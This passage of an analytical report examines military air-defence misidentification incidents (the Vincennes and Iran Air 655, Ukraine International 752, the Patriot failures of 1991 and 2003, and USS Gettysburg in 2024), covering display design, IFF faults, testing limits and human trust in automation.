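Fogarty offered two explanations. The coordinator may have swapped the figures for range and altitude, or called out a falling range that listeners took for altitude. Or he may have been so sure of an F-14 attack that he unconsciously changed the data to fit, which a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist called "scenario fulfillment". The crew's memories were certainly unreliable. Several remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet before or during the engagement, but it descended through that height only 33 seconds after the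 first missile hit it.

A third explanation is that the captain asked about the airliner using a track number that had been reassigned to another aircraft. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had numbered it 4131. American ships shared their tracks over a data link, and the software matched the two tracks and kept 4131. According to Cox, it then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, his crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots.

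Fogarty concluded that no such mix-up had occurred, because no two aircraft had held the same number at the same time. But one person using the old number after the change would have been enough to cause one. His timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. At least two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at around 450 knots, a speed it never reached. However, the system dropped 4474 forty seconds later, probably before the coordinator reported a descent, and the tapes did not record what the captain selected on his own console. The reused number explains the wrong speed fairly well, but the reported descent less well.

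The displays made this harder to notice. The captain, Will Rogers, relied on four large screens that showed each track's position, course, speed and label but could not show its current altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console. Rogers did not normally use his, and he had set his display to the gunboats. His air-warfare adviser, Commander Lustig (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*), had a read-out directly in front of him. He passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the read-out, and later said he had no reason to doubt the men who made them.

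Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. At about 10 miles he had less than a minute left to decide. His crew had told him that an aircraft with a military code was ignoring warnings, descending and accelerating towards his ship. He turned the firing key at 06:54, about seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner.

### Did the mistakes matter?

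The senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about whether the errors were critical. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that none were. He reasoned that without the F-14 identification, the track would have remained "assumed hostile" and Captain Rogers would have treated it the same way. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty himself wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data from his computers.

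Crist and Fogarty have the stronger argument. Crowe's argument mostly shows how little an airliner could do to prove it was harmless. A civil transponder code could be a disguise, an attacker could use an air corridor as cover, and not answering radio warnings counted against the airliner. Altitude was one of the few remaining signs, and Fogarty called it one of the most useful for showing that an aircraft was harmless.

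Crowe also said that Aegis had performed as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Both points are fair. The system had the correct position, speed, altitude and civil code for the airliner throughout. But the design included an indicator that kept querying the wrong place and large screens that did not show altitude.

The Sides had a less capable radar, but its captain, David Carlson, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He saw a gradual climb and no signals from a fighter's radar. He also pointed his missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his, but they were not reading the system's output. The admiral who agreed to the engagement also relied partly on his confidence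 in Aegis.

The first public account repeated the crew's errors. Crowe initially said that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradict all three. Cox adds that the Navy at first withheld the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats, against standing orders. Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, and later admitted that it wasn't. This weakens his argument that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had started the fight. Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice.

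### Ukraine International 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation and placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and short-range missiles, operated by the Revolutionary Guards. A Guards general said afterwards that fingers had been "hovering over buttons" and that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times. No American attack came that night, so those reports were false alarms as well.

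Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a team with access to classified intelligence, found no reason to question the times in Iran's official reports. The Boeing 737 took off at 06:12. At 06:13:56 the Tor operator began to assess it and classed it as a threat. According to Iran, he tried to report it at 06:14:19. He fired the first missile at 06:14:39, 43 seconds after he began his assessment. The missile exploded near the aircraft 17 seconds later. He fired the second at 06:15:09, and the burning aircraft crashed at 06:18:23.

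Iran's final report said that the launcher's direction readings were wrong by 105 degrees. A radar on a vehicle measures an aircraft's direction relative to the vehicle. The computer converts this to a compass bearing by adding the vehicle's heading, which it takes from a navigation unit that has to be aligned to north. If that alignment is 105 degrees out, so is every bearing. For example, an aircraft at 135 degrees (south-east) would appear at 240 degrees (roughly south-west). The airport lay south-east of the launcher, and the operator expected missiles from the direction of Iraq, to the south-west.

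This kind of error is hard to notice from inside the vehicle because all the tracks rotate together and look consistent with one another. It presumably did not affect the missile's aim, since the launcher's own radar tracked the aircraft and guided the missile. Distance, speed and altitude should also have remained correct. The unit therefore had data showing an object climbing at an airliner's speed, though the Canadian team could not establish how precisely the operator's screen displayed altitude.

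The main safeguard required the operator to ask a coordination centre to verify a target and approve the shot. Iran said that his message never reached the centre and that he fired when no answer came. According to the published times, he waited 20 seconds. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that heavy traffic had overloaded the network or the people receiving messages. It also criticised Iran for not saying whether there was a backup.

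The control tower asked for military clearance for Ukraine International 752 at 05:52 and had it by 05:55, so part of the Iranian military knew that the airliner was about to leave. Nobody outside Iran knows whether that information reached the launcher. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian interrogators may use a different frequency band from civil aircraft, and it is unclear whether this launcher had an interrogator.

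### The Iranian and Canadian reports

| Iran's final report | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|
| The launcher was misaligned by 105 degrees | Likely, and consistent with the equipment |
| This happened when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54 | Doubtful, since so short a move would not normally require realignment |
| The unit was on standby until 06:07 | Not credible on a night of the highest alert |
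| The operator mistook the airliner for a threat | Likely |
| He tried to contact the coordination centre | Unconfirmed |
| He fired without permission | Nothing found to contradict it |
| The system reported that the second missile had failed | Video suggests that it exploded, but the damage is unknown |
| The risk of misidentifying departing flights was low | Severely flawed |

The dispute about standby matters because it affects whether the operator's superiors could have discovered the misalignment in time. The previous departure had left at 05:39, so if the radar was off until 06:07, Flight 752 was the first departing airliner that the operator could have seen since the move, and his superiors had little chance to discover the problem. If the radar was on, four earlier departures since 04:54 should also have appeared to come from the south-west, and the operator should have reported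 them. The Canadian team concluded that his command very likely missed several chances to correct the launcher or take it out of service.

That conclusion is plausible but rests on inference, because Iran has not released the unit's recordings. Canada was not a neutral party, because it lost 55 citizens, and readers cannot check its classified sources. But Iran's investigators excluded the military's conduct from their inquiry, which is a serious omission when a military unit fired the missiles. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) lists among its main questions why airlines were still flying in Iranian airspace hours after the missile attack. The Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the shooting.

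### Why an accuracy test would have missed both faults

The two accidents call for different remedies. The crew of the Vincennes already had the correct altitude on their consoles, so another radar would not have helped much, but a clearer display might have. The Tor's operators had a wrong bearing, which a clearer display would only have made more convincing. Comparing it with data from any other radar near Tehran would have revealed the error.

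Suppose that engineers had tested each system on 10,000 tracks and found one error. Such a test measures how often a computer puts good data in the wrong class, as Patriot's software did in 2003, but neither airliner was shot down because of that kind of error. On the Vincennes, the test would have counted Flight 655 as a success, because the recorded track was correct. The mistakes came later, when people attached a stray reply to the track and reported a descent without checking. Testers of a Tor would normally align the launcher first, so the test would not include the misalignment fault. Misalignment also affects every track at once, so an average of one error in 10,000 does not show how a badly set-up launcher will behave for a whole night.

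A wider test could have found both faults if it had included the crew, the equipment setup and the links to headquarters, and had counted wrongful shots by the whole unit. Fogarty proposed a step in this direction, with live missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners and send civil codes.

### What changed afterwards

Fogarty also recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether a track was climbing or descending. Other proposals covered training for IFF operators, research on stress, and radio warnings that quoted an aircraft's transponder code so that its pilot would know which aircraft was being warned. The Secretary of Defense approved most of these proposals and sent them to the Navy for action, but that does not prove that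 the Navy made every change. Better displays have not ended such mistakes on Aegis ships, as the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024.

Closing the airspace prevents airliners from being misidentified, whatever the cause of the error, because none are flying there. The loss of Flight 655 led the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, to issue guidance on military activities that could endanger airliners. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, further recommendations included timely airspace closures and early warnings to airlines.

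Iran had this guidance in 2020 but kept most of its airspace open and issued no warning to airlines before Flight 752 left. The US aviation regulator barred US carriers from Tehran's airspace at 03:40, citing the risk of "miscalculation or misidentification", but Ukraine was not on its distribution list. Iran issued its first official notices at 09:19, three hours after the crash, and they did not cover the area around Tehran.

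Canada has since made permanent an office that warns airlines about conflict zones, and has pressed ICAO to make investigations more independent when a state shoots down a civil aircraft. Iran said it had acted on its findings, but as of June 2021 it had described no change in how its missile crews align their launchers, identify aircraft or obtain permission to fire.

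## The Patriot system in 1991 and 2003

The American Patriot system ran entirely on rules that programmers had written by hand, and it made both kinds of error in the two US-led wars against Iraq. In 1991 a rounding error caused it to miss a ballistic missile that killed 28 soldiers. In 2003 it misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles and shot two down.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers, more than any other attack on Americans in the Gulf War, and wounded 97 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, no Patriot fired at it.

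Six Patriot batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports. One, Alpha Battery, covered the air base, and its computer had been running for over 100 hours without a break. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the failure to the way this computer kept time.

Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be next and then processes echoes only from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms that it is a Scud and tracks it; otherwise, the system ignores it. This reduces false alarms, since noise or a slow aircraft is unlikely to appear in the predicted place, but an error in the prediction will make the system miss a real missile.

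To make the prediction, the computer needs the target's velocity and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so after an hour it read 36,000. Converting this to seconds means multiplying by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. Its digits go on forever, and Patriot's 1970s computer could hold only 24 of them. GAO did not print the multiplication, but its results match a value of 0.1 cut off after 23 binary places, which would leave one digit for the plus or minus sign:

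stored value of 0.1 = 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.09999990463

error per tenth of a second ≈ 0.00000009537 seconds

tenths of a second in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

clock error after 100 hours ≈ 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move as the error grew.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
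|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the missile would have been far outside the gate. The Army's Patriot project office said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. After 100 hours, the gate had shifted five times as far.

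GAO's explanation has a gap. A prediction depends on the time between one detection and the next, so the errors would have almost cancelled out if the computer had converted both times in the same way. The computer presumably combined the inaccurate time with a more accurate one, but GAO doesn't identify where.

The Army had known about the drift for two weeks, since the project office received Israeli data on 11 February showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so a simple calculation would have given the 20-hour limit, but nobody did it because officials assumed that American crews were not running their systems for that long. Patriot's designers had expected it to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, but in Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and ran for days.

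The project office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long a run would cause this. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army documents, reports that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. GAO says it reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Both dates may be right, since the software still had to travel within the country.

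The fault was discovered only because Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had the same recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

Nobody knows whether Alpha Battery would have saved the barracks if its clock had been right. The Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they engaged in the war, and later lowered its claim to 24 destroyed warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes two much lower estimates. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warheads, and a congressional study estimated between zero and four successful intercepts.

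### The Tornado

The Army nevertheless came out of the 1991 war with great confidence in Patriot. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode, but no losses. He thinks the Army's pride in the system turned into complacency.

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no role against aircraft, though it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, but Patriots fired at aircraft because the system had misidentified them as missiles. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, questioned in the Los Angeles Times why Patriots were shooting at aircraft.

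At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, returning from Iraq, had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the crew. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply, and the crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

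The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had access to American witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The inquiry criticised the criteria the Patriot computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles, which included flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado met them when it began to descend. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria could miss an unfamiliar missile, but that risk was small because the coalition had studied Iraq's weapons for years.

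The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator later checked that the switches were set correctly. But some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but a crew who didn't know that theirs had failed would have had no reason to follow it.

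IFF was less of an independent check than it appeared. The missing reply helped the computer classify the Tornado as a missile, and then gave the crew no reason to doubt that classification. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, but if the whole transponder had lost power, it would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

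Poor communications may have caused the missing codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also had no data link to the wider air picture, with which they might have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Planners had also designed the Tornado's return route without considering where the Patriots were.

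The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence at anything that the system classified as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's safeguards for aircraft apply only to targets that the computer classifies as aircraft. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

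The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two may have measured from different points. A minute might have been long enough to ask a neighbouring battery about the track, while ten seconds would barely have been long enough to read the screen.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that an IFF failure caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and was not negligent. The British inquiry agreed about the IFF fault and the rules, but it was right to go further. Some transponders are bound to fail over tens of thousands of flights, and a safe air defence system has to allow for that.

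McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses the Tornado accident to argue that a system can be unsafe even when none of its parts breaks. The accident only partly fits this argument, because the transponder did break. But the classification rule worked as written, and the Patriot crew followed their training and rules of engagement. The software and the crew might both have passed separate tests.

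### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 fighter about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Central Command's statement to the Associated Press. The Defense Science Board says the battery was mistaken for an enemy one.

The National Interest's *Fact* quotes an account of other aircrews who had to release chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvre hard and call radar planes for help after a Patriot locked on to them. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns. On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him.

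After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the computers in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was meant to give people a second look at each target.

Hawley describes how the new safeguard led to an unintended launch. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. Near the supposed target, the interceptor switched to its own seeker. Hawley believes the seeker found no missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

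Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told headquarters, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

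The accounts disagree about whether the computers misclassified a real aircraft or reported an object that wasn't there, and about whether the director meant to fire. Central Command's summary did not explain how a jet could look like a much faster missile, and Hawley's later version removes the need for an explanation. But he published that version 14 years after the event, and his 2007 study describes the jet as misclassified. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what had failed in these incidents.

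In either version, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than the operators thought. Patriot batteries use the same kind of radar and much the same software, so whatever caused an error in one could easily cause the same error in the other.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the shot after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced it would take no disciplinary action.

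### Two errors in 11 or two in 41,000

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two killed friendly aircrew, a fratricide rate of 18% in Hawley's study. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties (individual flights) in the same 30 days, so the two errors equal about 0.005% of sorties, or one in 20,500.

| Errors counted against | Rate | Question it answers |
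|---|---|---|
| 11 American engagements | 18% | When a battery fired, how often did it shoot down a friend? |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 0.005% | How often did a flight end with a Patriot shooting it down? |
| About 60 Patriot fire units | 3% | How likely was a given unit to shoot down a friend in this war? |
| Millions of possible observations | 0.0001% or less | How often did a chance to observe a friendly aircraft lead to a loss? |

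An officer deciding whether to approve a shot needs the first figure. Of the 11 shots, 9 were at real threats, a precision of 82%, though the true rate is very uncertain with so few shots. A pilot needs something closer to the sortie figure, but 0.005% is probably too low for anyone who flew near a Patriot, because it includes flights that never came within range of one.

The 18% depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and the batteries had engaged them all and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the sortie figure would be the same, but the fratricide rate per engagement would fall to 2 in 902, or about 0.2%. The actual rate would probably have been higher, since a heavier attack would probably have caused more confusion and more errors.

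None of these figures measures how often the software misclassified an aircraft. They exclude any misclassification that the crew caught or that disappeared when the aircraft turned. They also exclude the lock on the F-16, because the Patriot never fired. The software's false alarm rate could therefore have been considerably higher than any rate based on aircraft lost.

### Warnings from earlier tests

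The 18% alarmed Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, and he asked Hawley's team to explain how the Army had reached that point. He worried about the crews' vigilance and what he called their "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 the team read the investigators' documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

Hawley found that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not include information about it. Officials assumed that operators would make up for the software's known weaknesses, but nobody tested whether they could. Evaluators tended to describe human errors in tests as training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed.

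Hawley did not put most of the blame on the operators. Over 25 years, upgrades had changed their job from controlling the system to supervising it, while their training still consisted largely of drills. The Army also put inexperienced people in important posts. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Hawley has a reasonable answer to the charge that this analysis relies on hindsight, which is easy to make about any account of warnings before an accident. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and he recalls that a member of the Army's investigating team told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. As a human factors specialist, he has an interest in finding human factors at work, but the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions about crews and control.

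In 2006 the Army tested PDB-6, a major software upgrade designed partly to correct the problems of 2003. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents similar to those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, though he did not publish a count. The test crews had not reached the required standard, and Hawley warned that when crews are poorly prepared, faults in the software cannot be separated from faults in the training. The results therefore show that the software and crews together still made dangerous errors, but not that the new software had failed.

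Hawley writes that these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release PDB-6 to the field. This was partly because test officials could require the equipment's managers to produce a plan for fixing a technical fault, but had no such power over the commands responsible for training.

### The case for automatic fire

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that batteries held their fire against six other missiles because of where the system predicted they would land.

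After the inflated claims of 1991, critics wanted to see the data for 2003. Postol also pointed out that the short-range missiles fired that year were much easier targets than Scuds. The board partly agreed, since the missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, but it argued that having to protect large areas and intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude had made the task harder. Its full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check the individual interceptions. But the board examined the evidence more closely than the Army did for its first claims in 1991, and the absence of damage supports the board's conclusions.

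The critics had a stronger point about testing. The Los Angeles Times counted only four operational tests of the PAC-3, the newest interceptor, before the war. In these, two of seven PAC-3 missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. None of the targets was a Scud. The tests also reveal little about friendly fire, because a system that can hit a target may still choose the wrong one.

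The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation, but it criticised the Army for using this setting in a war with nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly flights. Hawley also supports a high level of automation against large salvoes, which could overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. He says operators who trust the system too little can be dangerous as well.

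Large salvoes have now occurred in combat. In June 2025 American and Qatari Patriots defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles, and CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reports no casualties among their personnel. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the largest single launch of Patriot interceptors in American history, according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched* (2025). The base was nearly empty, so the engagement probably tested interception much better than it tested telling friends from enemies.

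Faster missiles strengthen the case for automation. Stars and Stripes (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Iran was firing extremely fast missiles that manoeuvre as they descend. Such missiles leave crews less time, and a rule that recognises ballistic missiles by their smooth, predictable fall may have to become broader. Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft fit a broader rule, the one for anti-radiation missiles.

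### What changed

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its controllers. The batteries fired no more missiles in the war and shot down no more aircraft. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting, and the coalition never found out what harm the restriction might have done. Similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

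The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that controllers check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. An airborne check could well have caught ZG710's fault, since the aircraft may not have responded to any IFF queries on its last flight.

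The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over firing. It also wanted better data links, because a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The United States eventually replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5.

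The Army tried out a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers. It was meant to move the decision to fire from two people in a van to a team with a wider view of the air battle. The Vincennes had such a centre when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, so more people and screens are not enough by themselves. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the Army still had to show that the new post would improve decisions without slowing them too much.

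By 2017 the Army had increased oversight of firing decisions, and instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. But training was not much longer than before, and crews still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gave no figures, so it is unclear whether they had become less common.

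## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and friendly fire since

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy fighters over the Red Sea because its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first shot destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed another Super Hornet. The Gettysburg used a much newer version of the Aegis system that the Vincennes had used in 1988. According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to go through a deep modernisation that included its air defences. The software presumably still followed hand-written rules, and none of the published accounts mentions machine learning.

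The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many of the conclusions blacked out. The public knows its contents mainly from journalists who read it.

### The night of the shootdown

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships. The Gettysburg had little practice in working with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A planned ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days for lack of a refuelling ship. The Gettysburg also took no part in planning the group's first strike on the Houthis, and the team in its combat information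 centre did not understand when the jets would leave and return.

The timeline below combines accounts from The Aviationist and Marine Corps Times. Its times are in UTC, which is three hours behind Yemen, so the shooting falls on 21 December.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches its attack on the Houthis |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data network between ships and aircraft, is down |
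| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with missiles and drones |
| As the jets return | New operators take over in the Gettysburg's combat information centre, and the ship reduces its radar coverage while a helicopter lands |
| 23:25–23:26 | The Gettysburg fires two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at two jets |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

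The crew had good reason to expect missiles. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the investigation found the group spent several hours defending itself against real cruise missiles and drones. A US official told TWZ that the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air, according to *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

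The group had also reassigned some of its strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors. Later that night, people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they would have had little reason to consider that an unidentified object flying towards the carrier might be friendly.

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. Its crew saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet, which had taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and accelerated. The missile fired at them passed about 100 feet, or one to two aircraft lengths, behind their jet after its motor burned out. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

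### What had stopped working

Several systems that should have identified the jets as friendly were faulty or had reduced coverage. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* has the most detailed public list.

| System | What it normally does | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Shares tracks, and lets each friendly aircraft report its own position and identity | Poor performance for weeks, with repeated outages |
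| IFF | Recognises friendly aircraft by their coded replies | Intermittent faults: old replies stayed on the display and some Mode 5 replies did not appear |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) | Combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks | The ship's IFF data did not always match up with these tracks |
| SPY-1 radar | Searches the air around the ship | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots |
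| E-2D radar plane | Watches the area from above | Radar problems |

Business Insider reported, in an article reposted by Ubirata Online, that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core system for working with other units. The problems affected identification, mutual tracking and weapons coordination.

As a result, the jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown". The Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 saw a missile symbol that the computer had assigned. On the Gettysburg, as far as public accounts show, people rather than software concluded that the unknown contacts were missiles. The equipment failed mainly by not giving them the evidence that the jets were friendly.

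According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators who had just come on duty did not know about the IFF fault. This matters because a missing reply means something different when the equipment is faulty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile are approaching the carrier. If IFF misses only 1% of friendly aircraft, an average of 0.2 of them will show no reply, along with the missile. A contact without a reply then has a 1 / 1.2, or 83%, chance of being the missile. If the ship's equipment loses half of all replies, about ten friendly aircraft will show none, and the chance falls to 1 / 11, or 9%. An operator who doesn't know about the fault sees the same thing on the screen in both cases.

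### Who knew that the jets were friendly

The strike group's staff saw the first sign of trouble at 23:25, when the group's lawyer noticed that an object previously labelled on the display as a cruise missile now had "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The investigation also faulted the admiral in charge of the strike group for not stopping the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Stopping it may have been hard, since the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. But the group's battle watch captain, who could have ordered the ship to hold fire or break off an engagement, did neither for almost five minutes, while other friendly jets might still have been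 in danger.

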